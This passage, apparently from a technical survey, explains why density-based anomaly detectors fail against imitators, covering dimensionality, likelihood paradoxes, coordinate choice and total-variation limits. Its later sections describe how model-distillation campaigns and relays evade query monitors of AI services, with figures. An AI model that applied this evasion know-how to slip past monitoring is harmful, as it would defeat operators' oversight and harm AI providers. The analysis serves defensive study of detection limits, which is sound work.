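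The numbers grow so fast because a neighbourhood of fixed size contains a smaller share of the units as features are added. Suppose units are spread evenly over a cube. With one feature, an interval covering 1% of the range contains 1% of the units. With ten features, a cube that contains 1% of the units has to cover 63% of the range of every feature, and with 100 features more than 95%. Units that far apart provide little information about one another. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) makes a similar point about the middle of the space. With 30 evenly spread features, the chance that a unit falls in the middle half of all of them is about one in a billion, so a million records will almost certainly leave that region empty, and two populations that differ only there will look the same in the data.

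Published limits on the number of features that kernel methods can handle are low. With 100,000 simulated units, the method in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard, 2021) struggled beyond five features when all the features mattered. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) calculates from the general rate that 10,000 units are enough for four features if the root-mean-square error may be 10%, but too few for even one feature if it must be 1%.

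Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, are more optimistic. They show that density estimation requires substantially fewer samples when judged by absolute error instead of squared error, and they give an example of a KDE with ten features. They also suggest that dependence between features causes as much trouble as sparse data. A detector has a further advantage because it only needs to rank the rarest units correctly. This may be why Hyndman and colleagues reported good results for lookout with up to about 20 features, far more than the table would suggest.

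### Settling for a rougher estimate

The Carnegie Mellon University notes call it hopeless to estimate a density precisely when there are many features, and recommend settling for an adequate approximation that finds where most of the population lies. One way is to use a wide, fixed bandwidth. The estimate then converges to a blurred version of the true density, at a rate in the sample size $n$ that doesn't depend on the number of features $d$.

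This can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. For the standard normal with ten features and a bandwidth of 1, estimating the blurred density at the centre to the accuracy used in the table takes only 33 units. (The constants still depend on $d$, and with 100 features the figure is about 18 million.) But a bandwidth of 1 is as wide as the cluster, and with ten features the blurred density at the centre is 1/32 of the true one. This does no harm if blurring keeps the units' densities in the same order, but it does when the population has several modes close together, because the blur fills the gaps between them.

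Another way is to treat the features as independent and multiply ten one-dimensional densities, each of which is easy to estimate. This can fail when features are correlated, as they are in the first section's example of light users near (15, 15) and batch users near (85, 85). Volume and night-time share each have modes at 15 and 85, so multiplying their densities gives four clusters of equal weight, including two where there are no customers, at (85, 15) and (15, 85). An account that runs huge jobs in the middle of the day would get the same score as a genuine customer and pass. An imitator therefore has to match each feature separately but can ignore the correlations between them.

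The notes describe less drastic versions. A "forest" keeps the dependence between selected pairs of features, so it requires estimating only one- and two-dimensional densities. A density tree repeatedly splits the space into boxes. If volume and night-time share were a selected pair, the forest would remove the two false clusters, but it can still miss dependence among three or more features at once.

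### Why near and far become alike

Neighbour methods don't estimate a density explicitly, but they have the same problem in a different form, called distance concentration. As features are added, all the distances between units become nearly equal.

If units have independent, standard normal features, the squared distance between two units is a sum of $d$ terms, one per feature, each with mean 2 and variance 8. The sum therefore has mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. The distance itself is about $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation of about 1. As $d$ grows, the typical distance increases but the spread around it stays about the same.

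With two features and 1,000 other units, the farthest unit from a given one is typically more than 50 times as far away as the nearest. With 100 features, the nearest is about 11 away and the farthest about 17, and with 10,000 features, about 139 and 144. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* cites a 1999 paper by Beyer and colleagues for this general effect, and adds that distances become nearly equal whenever the sample grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of features, as it always does in practice.

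With many features, a $k$-th-neighbour distance depends mostly on accumulated noise. Consider a unit that is five standard deviations out on one feature and ordinary on the rest. With only that feature in the profile, fewer than one benign unit in a million is as extreme. With 100 features, about 5% of benign units are farther from the centre than this one, because small deviations on the other features add up. With 10,000 features, about 43% are. A perfect density estimate would not fix this, because the density of a standard normal depends only on distance from the centre. Adding features that carry no information about harm therefore makes a suspect harder to detect, even for an operator with unlimited data.

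Features that carry information have the opposite effect. Suppose two clusters differ by one standard deviation on each of 100 features. The clusters overlap heavily on any single feature, but across all 100, two units from the same cluster are about 14.1 apart and two from different clusters about 17.3. That gap is roughly three standard deviations, so a neighbour method can separate the clusters easily. How well such a method works therefore depends less on the number of features than on how many of them vary independently for reasons unrelated to what the operator wants to find.

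Real data often varies in fewer ways than its number of features suggests. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that many features may be noise, or that the data may lie near a curve or surface inside the larger space. Finding that structure makes the density much easier to estimate.

### The densest profile may never occur

Even when the density is known, a point with high density may not be typical if there are many features. In a standard normal with 100 features, the density at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$. The density is highest at the centre, at $e^{50}$ (about $5\times10^{21}$) times the density at distance 10. Yet about 99.5% of units lie between 8 and 12 from the centre, and the chance that a unit lies within 5 is about 1 in $10^{15}$.

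For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the probability of a point landing in a thin shell at distance $r$ from the centre is roughly the density there multiplied by the shell's volume, which grows as $r^{99}$. The density is highest near the centre, where the shells have almost no volume, and falls to almost nothing far away, where their volume is large. The probability therefore peaks at a distance of $\sqrt{99}$, just under 10.

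A profile at the centre is exactly average on all 100 features, whereas a real benign account always differs from the average on some of them. Yet a detector that flags low density rates the central profile as the least anomalous possible. The centroid detector in the first section made the same error, but a density estimate corrected it because that population had two clusters. Here the population has one cluster and the density is already exact, so a better estimate would not help.

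The typical set is a way of describing where the units really are. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the standard definition. For a density $p$, it consists of the sequences of $N$ independent draws $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$ that satisfy

$$\left|\,H(p)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right|\le\epsilon,$$

where $H(p)=-\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]$ is the entropy and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The entropy is the average surprisal, the score from the previous section, so a sequence is typical if its average surprisal is close to what the population produces on average. As $N$ grows, the probability that a sequence falls in the typical set approaches 1. One profile with 100 independent features behaves much like a sequence of 100 draws.

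A typicality test flags a unit whose surprisal is too high or too low. For a standard normal distribution with 100 features, the surprisal averages 141.9 with a standard deviation of 7.1. A unit with the average value on every feature has a surprisal of 91.9, about seven standard deviations below the mean, so the test flags it.

The typicality test uses only one number. A profile that is average on 99 features and ten standard deviations out on the last has a distance from the centre of exactly 10 and a surprisal of 141.9. It passes the typicality test perfectly and also passes the density threshold, even though its last feature is clearly abnormal.

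### Neural density models

With enough data and a flexible model, a neural network can learn a density for objects as complicated as photographs. A normalizing flow, for example, is a network that maps each image $x$ to a code $z$ of the same size through an invertible function $f$, trained so that the codes of real images look like draws from a simple distribution such as a standard normal. The density of an image is then

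$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Researchers call the density that such a model assigns the "likelihood". They use "out-of-distribution detection" to mean spotting inputs from a different source than the training data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs left out of training and of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value with the model, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 photographs came to 3.464 and the house numbers to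 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a much higher likelihood to images unlike those it was trained on.

The histograms showed that the whole set of house numbers had shifted, not just a few images. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, also gave a higher likelihood to MNIST's handwritten digits. PixelCNN models and variational autoencoders behaved the same way. Averaging five independently trained models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

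Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two collections have similar average pixel values but that SVHN varies less around them. The variances they used for the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. They used an approximation to show that this difference would lead a simplified version of Glow to assign SVHN higher likelihood, whatever the model's parameters. SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it, much as the all-average profile sits inside the shell of ordinary units. They confirmed this by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both collections. They were not studying adversaries, but an adversary could grey an image without knowing the model or making the image resemble a real photograph.

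These results are from 2018, and the models have improved greatly since, but *The Signal in the Noise* (May 2026) still treats the likelihood as an unreliable indicator of anomalies. It reviews two main explanations. One is that regions of high density can lie outside the typical set. The other is that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features such as local texture, which differ little between collections, and only slightly on what the image shows.

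Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also try to explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them such a high likelihood. They argue that the model puts a high density on a region with almost no volume. Their example is a three-dimensional density with two normal clusters. The main cluster is a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is a thin thread, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and it carries only a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The thread is denser at its centre than the sheet whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.0001$ and $\varepsilon=0.000001$, the thread is about 100 times as dense as the sheet but supplies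 only one sample in 10,000.

Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data can vary around a given point. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Simpler images have a lower intrinsic dimension, which explains why the problem does not occur in reverse. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both high. They estimate the dimension from the trained model. One estimator they describe, for diffusion models, counts the independent directions that point away from the surface around which the data lies, and subtracts that count from the total number of dimensions. Estimating the intrinsic dimension from neighbouring records would run into the difficulty described at the start of this section. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) calculates that one such method needs about 19 neighbours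 for dimension 2, 528 for dimension 20, and $2.6\times10^{14}$ for dimension 200.

Kamkari and colleagues report results that match or beat the best methods built on the same models. Their argument assumes that the two kinds of data don't overlap, which is reasonable for house numbers and horses. The assumption is much less reasonable for an adversary who copies benign units. An imitation as varied as the original wouldn't have a low intrinsic dimension either.

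*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (February 2026) starts from entropy instead. If $P$ is the training population, $Q$ the other one and $p_\theta$ the model, the average log-likelihood of $P$ minus that of $Q$ equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits each population. A good model fits $P$ much better than $Q$, which makes the first two terms together positive. But if $Q$ has far less entropy than $P$, the last two terms can outweigh them, and $Q$ gets the higher likelihood. The paper shows that raising the entropy of out-of-distribution inputs improves detection, and confirms this on ten pairs of image collections, including some of the classic failures.

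Several other repairs also adjust the likelihood before comparing it with a threshold:

- Typicality tests flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low.
- Likelihood ratios divide the likelihood by the one that a second, more general model assigns, so that whatever makes an image easy for any model cancels out.
- Input-complexity corrections do much the same with the help of a compression program, which gives flat or simple images a short code.
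- A method based on the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion trains several models and penalises inputs on which their likelihoods disagree. This uses more information than the plain average that failed for Nalisnick and colleagues, but it costs several training runs.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) objects that all of these reduce the model's evidence to one number or a few. The profile with 99 average features and one extreme one shows why this matters. The paper's alternative keeps the likelihoods from every node inside the model, but it judges batches of inputs rather than single ones. *The Signal in the Noise* tests single inputs by using a flow to convert an image into noise and checking whether the resulting values fit the expected distribution. Such a test could catch the profile with one extreme feature, because a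 hundred draws from a standard normal are almost never 99 zeros and a ten.

As of 2026, researchers have good partial explanations and several fixes that work on standard image collections, but they don't agree on a single cause. These collections are also an easy test, because nobody designed their images of house numbers and clothing to imitate another kind of input.

### Changing the coordinates

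All these explanations leave open the possibility that a good enough density model, properly read, would settle which inputs are anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh argue that it would not. Their starting point is that a density depends on the scale of measurement. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses each profile $x$ as $f(x)$, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

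The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. This can change how the units rank by density, even though they are the same units and no information has been lost.

Suppose the natural logarithm of the number of requests an account sends per month is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the median account sends 1,000. The operator knows this distribution exactly and flags the 1% of accounts with the lowest density. He can measure volume as a count, a logarithm, or a percentile rank.

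| Scale | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|
| Count | fewer than 13 requests, or more than about 10,240 |
| Logarithm | fewer than 76 requests, or more than about 13,140 |
| Percentile rank | no basis for choosing, because the density is the same everywhere |

Two detectors each use a perfect density and flag exactly 1% of accounts, but one measures requests as a count and the other uses a logarithmic scale. Both scales are ordinary choices. The logarithmic detector flags an account with 50 requests but not one with 12,000, while the count detector does the opposite.

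Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any assignment of scores to profiles, an invertible change of coordinates that alters just one feature can turn those scores into the densities. Percentile ranks also have a counterpart for many features, which makes the density uniform, so neither the density threshold nor the typicality test can be used to separate inliers from outliers. Fixing the overall distribution in advance, for instance as a standard normal, doesn't help when there are two or more features. For any chosen inlier and outlier, some change of coordinates swaps their densities but leaves the population's distribution exactly the same.

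In one constructed image, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels look anomalous, but they have the same density as the black ones, because they all have nearly the same colour while the black ones spread over a thousand times as much colour space. A detector that uses the true density therefore flags only the grey pixels. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) adds a numerical example in which a change of variables aligns the ordinary units with the anomalous ones, and searching for low density then fails.

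The mathematics is undisputed, but the argument also relies on the principle that, given unlimited data, a detector should flag the same inputs in any coordinates. An operator could question this principle on the grounds that he chose his features for a reason. For example, he may measure volume on a logarithmic scale because he considers the step from 100 requests to 1,000 as important as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Le Lan and Dinh would largely accept this. They grant that people rarely design features to defeat a detector, but object that the choice usually goes unexamined, as when a camera's settings determine the pixel values.

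A stronger objection is that some anomalies never occur in the benign population, so their density is zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, partly because even a little noise makes two populations overlap. They mention concurrent work that makes the opposite assumption and attributes the failures to badly fitted models. Le Lan and Dinh's assumption seems right for mimicry, because an imitator deliberately picks profiles that benign units also have.

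The ratio of two densities, $p_{\text{benign}}(x)/p_{\text{other}}(x)$, does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. To use the ratio, the operator has to state what he expects the other population to look like. Le Lan and Dinh point out that an ordinary density threshold also relies on such an assumption, since it amounts to a threshold on the ratio with a uniform distribution as the denominator. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the likelihood is the best possible detector if anomalies are uniformly distributed.

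Assuming that harmful accounts are uniformly distributed requires choosing a scale. If they are spread evenly over request counts up to 100,000, 90% of them send more than 10,000 requests. If they are spread evenly over the logarithm of the count, from 10 to 100,000 requests, only a quarter do. An operator who uses a density threshold has assumed one or the other, even if he hasn't thought about it. An adversary who knows the assumption can aim for the region where it is wrong.

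### Compressing the profile

The usual remedy for too many features is to compress each unit into a few features and estimate their density. The compression may be a statistical summary or part of a neural network, as in the detector that Carlini and Wagner examined. Järve and colleagues likewise fitted their density model to features from a pre-trained image network, ResNet-18, rather than to pixels.

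By the earlier table, compressing ten features to three reduces the required sample from about 842,000 units to 67. Compression also removes noise features, which otherwise hide a suspicious point, and it can reduce data that lies near a curve or surface to its true dimension. The density of such data is hard to estimate in the original space. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, if points lie exactly on a circle, their density in the plane is effectively infinite and cross-validation gives a bandwidth of zero.

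*High-Dimensional Density Estimation via SCA* (2009), in an application to 608 hurricane tracks, notes that keeping more dimensions preserves more information about each track but makes the density harder to estimate. The paper considered two, three and four dimensions because it judged KDE unreliable beyond four with so few tracks. It chose three by comparing simulated tracks with the observed ones.

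The detector can't pick up any difference that the compression discards, because two units with the same compressed profile get the same score, whatever the bandwidth or the threshold. A common compression method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the population varies most. Suppose an operator records how many requests an account sends and how many of the replies it opens. Nearly all customers open nearly every reply, so their profiles lie close to a diagonal line, and position along that line captures almost all of the variation. An account that sends 1,000 requests and opens no replies then gets the same compressed profile as one that sends 500 and opens 500, even though the first account is far from every other account in the original two features.

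The method discarded that direction because ordinary customers hardly vary along it, which is also why a deviation along it is so suspicious. An operator can repair this case by keeping the distance from the line as an extra feature. It is harder to tell what is missing from a neural network's features, because a network trained to recognise objects may discard any details that don't help with that task. The coordinate problem also remains, since Le Lan and Dinh show that even features containing only relevant information can be rescaled to produce any ranking by density.

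The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. The Carnegie Mellon notes show that this distance is the same under any smooth one-to-one change of coordinates. Compression isn't one-to-one. It can bring the benign and adversarial populations closer together but never move them further apart, as the next section proves, so no density estimate applied afterwards can recover the difference lost in compression.

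## When is an imitator impossible to detect?

Total variation distance puts a ceiling on what any detector can achieve. Let $P$ be the distribution of benign profiles and $Q$ the distribution of the adversary's profiles. A detector that sees only the profile flags some set $A$ of profiles, so its false positive rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. The distance is the largest difference between the two distributions over all sets, and $A$ is one of those sets. Therefore

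$$Q(A)-P(A)\;\le\;\sup_B|Q(B)-P(B)|\;=\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of typical inputs and the imitator's inputs. Randomising the detector doesn't help, because a randomised detector just chooses at random which set of inputs to flag, and the bound holds for every such set.

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) applies this to software that universities use to recognise essays written by AI. If the distance is 0.05 and the university accepts false accusations against at most 1% of honest students, the software catches at most 6% of the machine-written essays. With the same figures, the service that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, would catch at most about 6 malicious requests and raise 99,999 false alarms.

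A detector reaches the full 6% only if the difference between the two distributions is concentrated in one place. For example, one kind of profile might make up 1% of benign units and 6% of adversarial ones, with all other profiles in the same relative proportions in both. If the difference is spread out, the detector catches fewer adversarial units. If a single feature is normally distributed in both populations and the adversary's mean is 0.125 standard deviations higher, the distance is again 0.05, but the best possible detector with a 1% false positive rate catches only 1.4% of adversarial units.

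*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses the inequality to bound the AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial unit gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one. Integrating the ceiling on the true positive rate over all false positive rates gives a maximum AUROC of $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$. At a total variation distance of 0.05, this maximum is 0.549, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

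In practice nobody knows the distance exactly. Garland points out that if a classifier has accuracy $a$ on an even mixture of the two populations, we can conclude only that the distance is at least $2a-1$. If the classifier fails, the populations may be close together, or the classifier may be poor. An imitator who gets past every detector in use may therefore still be detectable.

### What compression does to the ceiling

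As claimed in the previous section, compressing a profile can't increase the distance. To see why, let $f$ be the compression and $B$ any set of compressed profiles. A unit lands in $B$ exactly when its original profile lies in $f^{-1}(B)$, the set of profiles that $f$ sends into $B$. Every comparison available after compression was therefore already available before it, and the largest difference over some of the sets can't exceed the largest over all of them. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality.

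The two sides of the inequality can differ greatly. Suppose a service records whether an account sends many or few requests and whether it opens the replies.

| Account | Benign | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Few requests, opens replies | 50% | 0% |
| Many requests, opens replies | 48% | 0% |
| Few requests, leaves replies unopened | 1% | 50% |
| Many requests, leaves replies unopened | 1% | 50% |

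Flagging every account that leaves its replies unopened catches all the adversaries and 2% of the benign accounts, so the distance is 0.98. If the operator keeps only the number of requests, 51% of benign accounts and 50% of adversarial ones send few, and the distance falls to 0.01. Merging two profiles adds their differences, so a surplus of benign accounts in one can offset a surplus of adversarial accounts in the other. Here a surplus of 50 percentage points and a deficit of 49 leave a difference of 1 point. *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (2022) proves the inequality by following this cancellation.

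The list of features summarizes the raw unit and leaves out some of its details, so an imitator needs to match only what the operator measures. The operator can raise the limit on how well imitators can be detected only by measuring something new.

### Matching a region is easier than matching a distribution

The ceiling applies to the best detector for a known adversary. A density threshold uses no information about the adversary, and it can fail to catch any imitators even when the ceiling is close to 100%.

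The earlier example had light users around (15, 15) and batch users around (85, 85). If each group is spread evenly over its disc of radius 10, only 0.5% of benign accounts are within 1 point of (85, 85). If an imitator keeps all his accounts in that small disc, the total variation distance between their distribution and the benign one is at least 0.995. A detector that flagged the small disc would catch all of his accounts, but a density threshold catches none, because the centre of a cluster is among the densest regions.

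The operator would have to know in advance which disc to flag. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) treats the problem as a game in which the operator chooses a rule within a permitted false positive rate, and an adversary who knows the rule then chooses his distribution. If the rule is deterministic and the adversary can choose any distribution, he picks an accepted profile every time and the detection rate is zero. The best randomised rule gives every profile that benign units ever have the same probability of being flagged. At a permitted false positive rate of 1%, it catches 1% of adversaries, which is no better than flagging 1% of units at random.

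El-Yaniv and Nisenson find conditions under which a density threshold is the best fixed rule in the worst case. Roughly, the adversary must be as able to attack through rare profiles as through common ones. If the adversary is known to prefer common profiles, other rules can do better. In one of their examples, three events have benign probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85%, the adversary's probabilities are 1%, 2% and 97%, and the permitted false positive rate is 10%. The operator can therefore reject the first event or the second, but not both. A density threshold rejects the first because it is rarer, which catches 1% of attacks, while rejecting the second would catch 2%.

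An imitator who copied the whole benign distribution would do slightly worse against a density threshold than one who stays at the centre of a cluster. With a 1% false positive rate, the first would be flagged 1% of the time, like any customer, while the second would never be flagged. But a group of imitators at the centre would raise the number of accounts there. About 5 of 1,000 benign accounts would be in the small disc, and 50 imitation accounts would raise the count to 55, although none of them looks odd alone. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that two sources whose distributions differ at all can be distinguished with enough independent samples. A later section examines detectors that compare many units in this way.

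### Borrowing another group's profile

In a population with one mode, an adversary whose work requires heavy overnight traffic can blend in only if such traffic is normal. If the population has several modes, he can choose which one to imitate. Someone copying a database in bulk can pose as a batch customer, and someone trying a few stolen passwords a day can pose as a light user. The distance to the nearest benign group limits detection. A new group joining the service can reduce that distance, even if the adversary's skill stays the same, but cannot increase it.

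Suppose a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the benign population and lies at distance $\delta$ from the adversary. By the first inequality, a detector with detection rate $d$ flags at least a share $d-\delta$ of that group. Its overall false positive rate $f$ is then at least $\pi(d-\delta)$, which rearranges to

$$d\le \frac{f}{\pi}+\delta.$$

If an imitator copies the batch customers perfectly, $\delta$ is 0 and $\pi$ is one half, so a 1% false positive rate allows at most 2% detection. The earlier bound allows 51%, because the imitator never looks like a light user and his distance from the population as a whole is therefore 0.5. The group bound is much tighter because it accounts for which customers the operator must flag to catch him.

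When the imitated group is small, the operator can catch the imitator by flagging everyone in the group. If the group makes up 0.5% of customers, this is possible within an overall false positive rate of 1%. Garland therefore distinguishes a limit on the average student's risk from a limit on each student's. If the writing of 10% of students is at a distance of 0.05 from AI writing, an average false positive rate of 1% allows up to 15% detection, but a 1% limit for each student allows at most 6%. To catch 80% of machine-written essays, the software would have to flag at least 7.5% of honest students on average.

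Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them at a real university. But the predicted pattern does occur. Garland cites a study in which seven widely used detectors labelled 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated.

### Typical of the population, unusual for the account

A bakery's account has stayed near (8, 12) for two years, sending a few requests during the day. One night it moves to (85, 85) and runs a huge batch job. Its new profile is in a region as dense as any in the population, so the detectors described so far accept it. But the account has never done anything like this before, and the most likely explanations are that its owner has started a new business or that someone has stolen the account.

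The detector has been using the global density, which pools everyone's records. The conditional density describes what is common for one particular account $a$. The two are related by

$$p(x)=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(x),$$

where $w_a$ is the share of records that come from account $a$. At (85, 85) the sum is large because of the batch customers, but the bakery's own term is practically zero.

*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants to take a 100-megabyte file from a computer through its owner's Dropbox folder. The owner rarely uses Dropbox and never uploads large files. The attacker has to keep each hour's total uploads, his own plus whatever the owner sends, within what is normal for this owner, so an upload that would be routine on a film editor's computer could reveal him.

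Conditional density can't lower the ceiling on average. Pooling drops the account name from each record, so by the data-processing inequality the pooled distance is never larger than the average distance between the imitator and the individual accounts. The bakery's ordinary behaviour doesn't overlap with batch work, so its distance from a batch imitator is 1.

The difficulty is finding enough data. Two years of monthly profiles give 24 records, which, by the table in the previous section, is just enough to estimate the density of two features at the centre of a cluster and too few for three. New accounts have no history. For the translator from the first section, a rare language would no longer look strange in ordinary months, because it is normal for her, but her one night of backlog would look as strange as the bakery's. An adversary who opens his own account and acts like a batch customer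 from the first day never departs from his own history. Conditional density therefore works better against stolen accounts than against accounts the adversary opened himself. A later section covers detectors that tie behaviour to an identity.

### The imitation still has to work

So far the adversary could choose any profile, but most profiles are useless to him. He needs an input that does the harmful job and also falls in the accepted region. If one exists, the detector's remaining benefit is how much less that input achieves than the one he would have preferred.

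Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write this search as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from a harmful input $x^0$ and looks for an altered version that minimises

$$\hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the attacker's estimate of the detector's suspicion score and the $x_i$ are $n$ benign examples. The sum is a kernel density estimate, so the attacker uses the defender's tool to find regions where benign inputs are common, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly he favours those regions. The distance limit $d_{\max}$ keeps the altered input close enough to the original to still work. Biggio and colleagues note that favouring these regions can require more changes to the input than minimising the suspicion score alone.

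Some applications restrict the attacker further. For example, he can't feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, so he can only add to it. If the attack needs an embedded script, padding may be enough to move the file into the accepted region when benign files often contain scripts, but no amount of padding will work when no benign file contains one.

When a working input does exist, the attacker weighs what it achieves against the risk of being caught. Petrova and colleagues model this with an expected reward of

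$$(1-\rho(x))\,R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is what the action $x$ earns if nobody notices and $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the detector flags it. They tested the model on data theft through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The thief hides pieces of the stolen data inside the names that he looks up. Using 20,000 real look-ups grouped into 20-second windows, they measured the total length of the names, their entropy and the number of special symbols, and allowed a 5% false positive rate. The reward was the length multiplied by the entropy, a rough stand-in for the amount of data stolen.

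The attacker's best action against a nearest-neighbour detector was worth 188 if it went undetected and had a 46% chance of doing so, for an expected reward of 87. The expected reward was 131 against a cluster-based relative of LOF, and 59 against a detector that Petrova and colleagues had trained to account for the attacker's reward. All three detectors had the same permitted false positive rate, so that rate is a poor measure of how much reward an attacker has to give up. The attacker's best action was never the safest one, because moving more data was worth roughly even odds of being caught.

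*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measures how much an attacker loses by evading detection while distilling an AI model, which means collecting its answers and training a smaller model on them. The smaller model initially scored 3.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. Training on 3,000 questions from a ready-made mathematics collection raised the score by 10.4 points, but detectors that looked at many accounts together usually caught this campaign. A campaign made of real users' prompts, with the share of mathematics raised to half, evaded every detector and gained 2.2 points. The best evasive campaign used questions rewritten in the style of ordinary users and gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the gain from the ready-made collection.

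Evading detection substantially reduced the campaigns' gains, but the evidence for this is narrow. Khilar used one small model, one set of problems and two training runs per campaign, and the evasive campaigns' gains amount to 4 to 18 problems out of 400. The reduction also disappeared when the smaller model already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format. One such model gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts, and natural-looking prompts worked as well as any others.

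An imitator can stay close to ordinary traffic and still send many more useful queries than an ordinary user. In Khilar's chat records, 1.48% of ordinary queries were useful for this kind of copying. The imitation that is hardest to detect uses real queries but makes the useful ones more frequent, and its distance from ordinary traffic is the increase in their share. At a distance of 0.05, the useful share can therefore rise to 6.48%, more than four times the ordinary level. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, that is about 1,275 useful queries instead of 291. Khilar calculates that a monitor that accumulated evidence over the whole period, and had been given the accounts to watch, would limit the imitator to about 51 extra useful queries.

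### Is a perfect imitation harmless?

An imitator whose units match a customer's in every respect may seem to be just another customer for the operator. On this view, the undetectable cases don't matter, because an adversary has to deviate from normal behaviour to do damage, and detectors are designed to find that deviation.

The argument is sound when the harm consists of something the profile measures. For example, an account floods a server by sending too much traffic, so if the detector measures volume and the account keeps to a normal customer's volume, it can't flood the server by itself. But the harm must also be visible in each account separately, because a thousand accounts with ordinary volumes can still overload a server built for half as many.

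Detection fails when the profile leaves out the harmful part. The detectors in the first section, for example, recorded that a program opened a file but not which file. Better features can fix that, but they can't help when the harm lies in what somebody does afterwards, because the entire unit, not just its profile, may then be identical to a benign one. For instance, a bank transfer to a fraudster posing as a landlord looks the same as a transfer to a real landlord.

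Distillation is one such case, because the answer to a mathematics question is harmless until someone trains a competing model on it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that two detectors flagged an attack that generated its own question templates and follow-ups, but could hardly distinguish benign traffic from questions drawn from a fixed pool. The paper's explanation is that such detectors have access to the queries but not to the attacker's intent or training procedure.

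Some attackers may not need to imitate anyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that two Chinese AI developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, passed their own customers' live conversations to Anthropic's Claude models and used the replies as training data. Khilar cites Anthropic's figures for one such relay, which forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Because these requests came from real users, the relay had an unlimited supply of useful queries that looked natural, which the other evasive campaigns Khilar describes lacked.

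If traffic from a relay's accounts has the same distribution as traffic from ordinary accounts, the total variation distance between them is zero, and no monitor that sees only queries can separate them. Khilar calls this match an assumption and did not simulate a relay. Six requests from six strangers may not fit together the way one person's requests do, and a relay that forwards only the most valuable requests would change the mix of topics. Either difference could reveal the relay to a monitor that examines whole accounts, even though every request is real.

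## What happened when researchers tested density-based detectors with imitation?

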